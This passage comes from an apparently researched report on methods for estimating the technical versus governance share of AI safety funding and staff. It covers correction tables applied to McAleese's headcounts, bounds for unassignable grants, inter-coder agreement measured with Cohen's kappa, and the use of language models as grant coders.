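This kind of help goes mostly to technical work, because policy researchers need little computing, so leaving it out lowers the technical share. If a field with £60 million of technical funding and £40 million of governance funding also received free computing worth £10 million for technical research, counting it would raise the technical share from 60% to 63.6%. Until public computing centres publish hours by project, it is safer to report this help separately than to add a guess at its value to the cash total.

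## Combining the corrections into a range: a worked example

So far, each correction to McAleese's 2025 headcount has started from his own totals. To get a single estimate, the table applies the corrections in order, starting with the totals McAleese first printed and treating his non-technical staff as governance staff. The last two rows are alternatives, and each starts from the row that excludes field-building.

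| Step | Technical | Governance | Technical share | Share from revised totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first printed | 620 | 489 | 55.9% | |
| Remove the smaller Apart Research row (10) | 610 | 489 | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Correct the Cambridge centre from 25 to 6 and the Berkeley centre from 10 to 18 | 618 | 470 | 56.8% | 56.0% |
| Set aside MATS, Constellation and LISA (48) as field-building | 570 | 470 | 54.8% | 54.0% |
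| Then move evaluators (100) to governance | 470 | 570 | 45.2% | 44.4% |
| Or leave out the EU AI Office (50) instead | 570 | 420 | 57.6% | 56.7% |

The final column repeats the steps starting from the revised totals in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, 604 technical and 500 governance FTEs, which already include a correction for Apart Research. This different starting point changes each share by less than one percentage point. The rows of the revised technical table add up to 604, or 629 with the closed organisations, although the line under the table still gives 645.

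The Apart Research row and the sizes of the two university centres are factual questions that a few emails could probably settle. Correcting the row lowers the share by 0.4 points, and correcting the sizes raises it by 1.3. Sorting field-building, evaluations and the EU AI Office requires judgement, and each choice in the table is defensible. Two careful people could therefore get 45.2% and 57.6% from the same data, and disagree about which side of the field is larger.

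These three choices can be combined in eight ways.

| Evaluators | Field-building | EU AI Office counted | EU AI Office left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Set aside | 54.8% | 57.6% |
| Technical | Kept as technical | 56.8% | 59.5% |
| Governance | Set aside | 45.2% | 47.5% |
| Governance | Kept as technical | 47.6% | 49.9% |

Technical staff are the majority only when evaluators count as technical. The other two choices change the technical share by a few points but never change which side is larger. With field-building set aside and the EU AI Office counted, moving only the UK AI Security Institute's 50 evaluators to the other category would leave 520 FTEs on each side.

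The order of the steps doesn't change the final counts, but it does change how many points each step appears to contribute. Leaving out the EU AI Office adds 2.8 points if evaluators are still counted as technical, and 2.3 if they have already been moved. An estimator should therefore publish the counts at each step as well as the shares.

### Bounds for work that cannot be assigned

Some work won't fit on either side under any rule, usually because nobody outside the organisation knows what the money paid for. An estimator can still find the lowest and highest possible shares by placing all of this work on the governance side, then all of it on the technical side. If X is the amount that can't be assigned,

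lowest share = T / (T + G + X)

highest share = (T + X) / (T + G + X).

The distance between the two is X / (T + G + X), the unassigned fraction of the total.

Field-building is the obvious candidate for X in the event dataset. The bounds of 31% and 79% found earlier are based on the assumption that 60% of the other grants are technical. The table starts from those bounds and shows how they change with the unassigned amount.

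| Treatment | Unassigned | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All field-building unassigned | $326.1 million | 31.2% | 79.2% |
| British taskforce's $125 million assigned, two thirds of it as technical | $201.1 million | 43.5% | 73.1% |
| All field-building unassigned, plus grants with no specific direction | $409.7 million | 27.8% | 81.5% |

Settling how to divide one large entry, the British taskforce, narrows the range from 48 percentage points to 30. The range still includes 50%, but an estimator could conclude that technical work is the larger side by finding that at least $44 million of the remaining $201.1 million is technical.

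The last row adds the $83.6 million of grants that the compiler could not assign to a specific direction. This probably makes the range too wide, because some of those grants are labelled as technical safety and one was for AI capabilities, which is neither technical safety nor governance.

### Why a range of this kind is not a confidence interval

McAleese tried to list every organisation, and the range from 45.2% to 59.5% comes from sorting that list in different ways. The range isn't a 95% confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty from studying a random sample instead of the whole population. If researchers drew many samples and calculated a confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. McAleese's range has no probability attached, and its midpoint isn't a best guess.

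The true share could also lie outside the range, because sorting choices don't correct factual errors. If Anthropic had 440 safety staff instead of 40, even the lowest figure would rise from 45.2% to 60.4%, above the top of the current range.

A confidence interval that accounts for sampling error can still leave out the uncertainty that arises when people classify the same items differently. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) estimated how much of the money that US foundations and charities gave to universities had a stated research purpose. Using one person's labels for a sample of grant descriptions, the estimate was $11.29 billion, with an interval of $10.3 billion to $12.2 billion that accounted only for sampling error. After two more people labelled the same sample and all three resolved their disagreements together, the estimate rose to $13.49 billion, well above the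 original interval.

### Why averaging published estimates may not help

Averaging several estimates works if their errors are independent, because some will be too high and others too low. Suppose each of n estimates has a typical error of σ and any two have errors with a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ · √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

Suppose three estimates are each typically off by 10 points. If their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 5.8 points. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by 9.3 points, so averaging barely helps.

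Estimates of the AI safety field share many sources. 80,000 Hours used McAleese's 2022 list in its 2023 estimate. The event dataset takes its newly founded organisations from an analysis of the field's growth, apparently McAleese's 2025 post, and McAleese in turn thanks Ryan Kidd of MATS for sharing data on organisations. A policy institute missing from one of these lists is likely to be missing from the next, and averaging the estimates won't correct the omission.

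Averaging estimates based on different definitions is no better. The average of 45.2% and 57.6% is 51.4%, which isn't the share under any of the eight combinations above. The two estimates are for different questions, and a donor who cares about either question would do better with the estimate for that question.

Labels from different language models aren't independent either. In Koomullil's study, three models from different companies all differed from the human reference label on 3.8% of the sampled texts. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on 0.2%. A majority vote among the models would keep all of these shared mistakes.

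### Written rules

An estimate is easier to trust if someone else could repeat it, which requires written rules for what to include and how to sort it. There are no standard rules. *How we define AI safety tools* explains that the Emerging Technology Observatory had to write its own definition of AI safety research for its database of research trends because no definition is widely accepted.

Without a written inclusion rule, readers can't tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight. One reader of McAleese's 2025 post asked about his criteria and was surprised that his list of non-technical organisations left out Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. McAleese replied that he had included the groups he could find that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it, and that he hadn't come across the ones the reader named.

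Sorting rules have to guard against likely mistakes. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) used a language model to classify education research awards from the US National Science Foundation. The model's instructions were to judge each proposal by its "primary intellectual purpose" rather than by isolated words, since a proposal can mention theory without being theoretical. A rule for AI safety grants could likewise specify that mentioning policymakers doesn't make a project governance work. Before classification, the researchers also excluded 73 of 8,715 awards whose abstracts were missing, very short or purely administrative.

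Many AI safety grants would fail a test like that, since their public description is little more than a title. The rules should therefore let coders (the people assigning the labels) mark a grant as unclear. For example, a rule might tell them to sort grants by who will act on the results, and to choose "unclear" if they can't tell from the description. The unclear grants then become the X in the bounds, so coders don't have to guess.

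Sorting rules usually need a trial run. In *Automated Coding of Communications in Collaborative Problem-solving Tasks Using ChatGPT* (2024), researchers looked for ChatGPT's most common mistakes and added feedback about them to its instructions to see if its coding improved. People can revise rules for sorting grants the same way after trying them on 20 or 30, as long as they measure agreement on grants they haven't discussed.

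### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two people who apply the rules independently will disagree about some grants. The simplest measure is the percentage on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. If both coders label nearly everything technical, they will agree on most grants even if neither reads the descriptions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed fraction of grants on which the coders agree. The term p_e is the fraction on which they would agree by chance if each coder used the labels in the same proportions but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce, and negative for less.

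Suppose two coders sort 100 grants as follows.

| | Coder B: technical | Coder B: governance |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: technical | 50 | 10 |
| Coder A: governance | 10 | 30 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 grants, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.80. Each rater labels 60% of the grants technical and 40% governance, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

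Now suppose they both label 78 grants technical and 2 governance, and again disagree on 10 in each direction. They still agree on 80%, but chance agreement rises to 79% and kappa drops to 0.05. In practice, the gap between raw agreement and kappa is smaller but still large. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), two models' ratings of text matched human ratings 79% of the time, but no model's kappa with them was above 0.44.

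Researchers often interpret kappa with a scale by Landis and Koch. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) lists 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial and anything higher as almost perfect. These labels are conventions, and a "substantial" kappa doesn't guarantee an accurate technical share.

Disagreements between coders change the technical share only if they don't cancel out. In the table above they cancel out, so both coders arrive at a technical share of 60% despite disagreeing on 20 grants. If A had called all 20 technical and B had called them all governance, A's share would be 70% and B's would be 50%, yet kappa would be slightly higher, at 0.60. An estimator should therefore publish the table of agreements and disagreements along with kappa.

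The bounds can also include grants that the coders classify differently. If both coders call 50 grants technical and 30 governance, and they disagree on 20, the technical share is between 50% and 70%. An estimate of funding should use the grants' dollar values instead of counts, because one disputed $10 million grant affects the range more than ten disputed $40,000 grants.

### How consistently people classify grants

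McAleese's FTE figures and the October 2024 analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants each depend on one person's judgement, so neither shows how much different people would agree on the classifications. The closest evidence comes from Koomullil's study of grants to universities. US foundations and charities describe the purpose of each grant on their tax returns, often in a few words such as "General support". The study covered 121,070 different descriptions, attached to grants worth $126.4 billion. Three people independently read a sample of 651, chosen so that descriptions covering more money were more likely to be included. They followed the same written rules to label each purpose as research, not research or unclear.

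All three coders agreed on whether the purpose was research for 77% of the descriptions, which covered 91% of the money. When one coder relabelled 150 of the descriptions some weeks later, only 75% of the new labels matched the old ones. Part of the disagreement between coders therefore comes from each coder's own inconsistency, which someone working alone would notice only by repeating the work.

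Two smaller studies suggest what affects agreement. For *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people independently sorted software-engineering papers by topic and by type of research. For *After the Award* (2026), researchers twice classified ten programmes that grant access to AI models.

| Study | Classification | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomullil, pairs of readers | Research or not | 82–87% | 0.51–0.64 |
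| Koomullil, pairs of readers | Research, not research or unclear | 61–70% | 0.34–0.48 |
| *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* | 22 topics | 65.9% | 0.62 |
| *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* | Three types of research | 86.4% | 0.68 |
| *After the Award* | Whether access is for a fixed term, and how long | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| *After the Award* | Who is liable for misuse or other problems | 6 of 10 | 0.36 |

Coders agreed perfectly on the length of the grant, which they could look up, but poorly on liability, which they had to interpret. Ten programmes are too few for precise figures, but the pattern is unsurprising. Similarly, a coder sorting AI safety grants can look up the funder's label but has to interpret the grant to identify its intended user or risk pathway.

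Koomullil's readers marked between 16% and 25% of the descriptions "unclear", and they disagreed most about when to use that label. Coders of AI safety grants would probably have the same difficulty, so the size of X is partly a matter of judgement. It seems reasonable to expect a kappa of about 0.5 or 0.6 from a first attempt at sorting grants into technical and governance, but nobody appears to have measured it.

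Discussing the disputed cases can change the result considerably. Koomullil's three readers discussed the 152 descriptions on which they had split over whether the purpose was research. Their joint decision differed from the original majority on 53, and 46 of those changed to research. The joint decisions aren't necessarily more accurate than a majority vote, since the readers could see all three original labels and didn't record their reasons.

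### Using language models as additional coders

Two people could code the event dataset's 79 itemised grants in a day. The 4,500 grants in Trace would take much longer, so using a language model is attractive. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* reports encouraging results, with kappas of 0.59 to 0.80 between the model and the two human coders, about the same as between the humans. But the model was coding research papers, which contain far more information than most grant records. In Koomullil's data, the three models gave different labels to 20% of the descriptions, covering 11% of the money.

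A sample checked by people can correct a model's bias. Suppose a model labels 62% of the money in a database as technical. Two people then agree on labels for 200 grants, drawn so that each grant's chance of selection is proportional to its size. If the model labeled 130 of the 200 technical and the people labeled 116 technical, the model's share is 7 points too high in the sample. Subtracting this from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 55%.

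Koomullil tested a more elaborate version of this method with eight sets of machine predictions, whose uncorrected totals ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. After correction with the same human labels, the totals differed by at most $0.4 billion, so the choice of model made little difference. But using a different person's labels as the reference changed the total by up to $3.93 billion.

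The choice of which grants to check also matters. Checking the largest grants first is sensible, though checking one with an obvious purpose improves the estimate little. When Koomullil simulated a budget of 100 human labels, choosing descriptions by both their value and the model's uncertainty reduced the typical error of the total by 42%, compared with choosing by value alone. The gain depended on how the prediction model was tuned and almost disappeared under one setting.

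### Publishing the rows

McAleese published his lists of organisations as spreadsheets, along with the code for his graphs. A reader found the duplicate Apart Research row because the individual entries were visible. A spreadsheet of grants should also give each row's source, the date of the data, both coders' labels and the final decision. Someone who thinks evaluations belong under governance can then relabel those rows and recalculate the share.

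### Comparing one year with another

A change in the technical share between two years is evidence of a trend only if both figures follow the same rules. McAleese's counts for 2022 and 2025 do not, because he changed both the list of organisations and how he estimated their past sizes. Anyone who changes a rule also needs to recode the earlier years under the new one.

The data for each year also has to be equally complete. One reader of the 2025 post thought the growth curves were beginning to flatten. McAleese explained that it was only September, so organisations founded later in the year were not yet in the data.

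Even with consistent rules, the direction of a trend can depend on which rules are chosen. McAleese dates all three evaluation groups to 2023, so classifying them as governance lowers the technical share in 2025 but leaves 2022 unchanged. The table uses his 2025 lists with the printed governance rows, and the two earlier assumptions about past sizes.

| Assumed past size | 2022 | 2025, evaluators technical | 2025, evaluators governance |
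|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 56.8% | 55.3% | 46.1% |
| Straight-line growth | 50.0% | 55.3% | 46.1% |

Assuming straight-line growth, the technical share rises by five percentage points or falls by four, depending on the sorting rule. Someone claiming a trend should check that it holds under each defensible rule, or say which rule it depends on.

Repeating the same search every year can also cover a different share of the field each time. A dataset published in 2026 used one language model to classify papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences across all years. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a known AI safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did. The 2019 sample is very small, and the search for links missed some, but the fall from 56% to 16% suggests that lists of safety organisations capture a shrinking share of technical research.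 A headcount based on such lists would then understate technical work more each year. The dataset can't show whether governance has the same problem, because only 26 of its 2,328 safety papers are about policy and governance.
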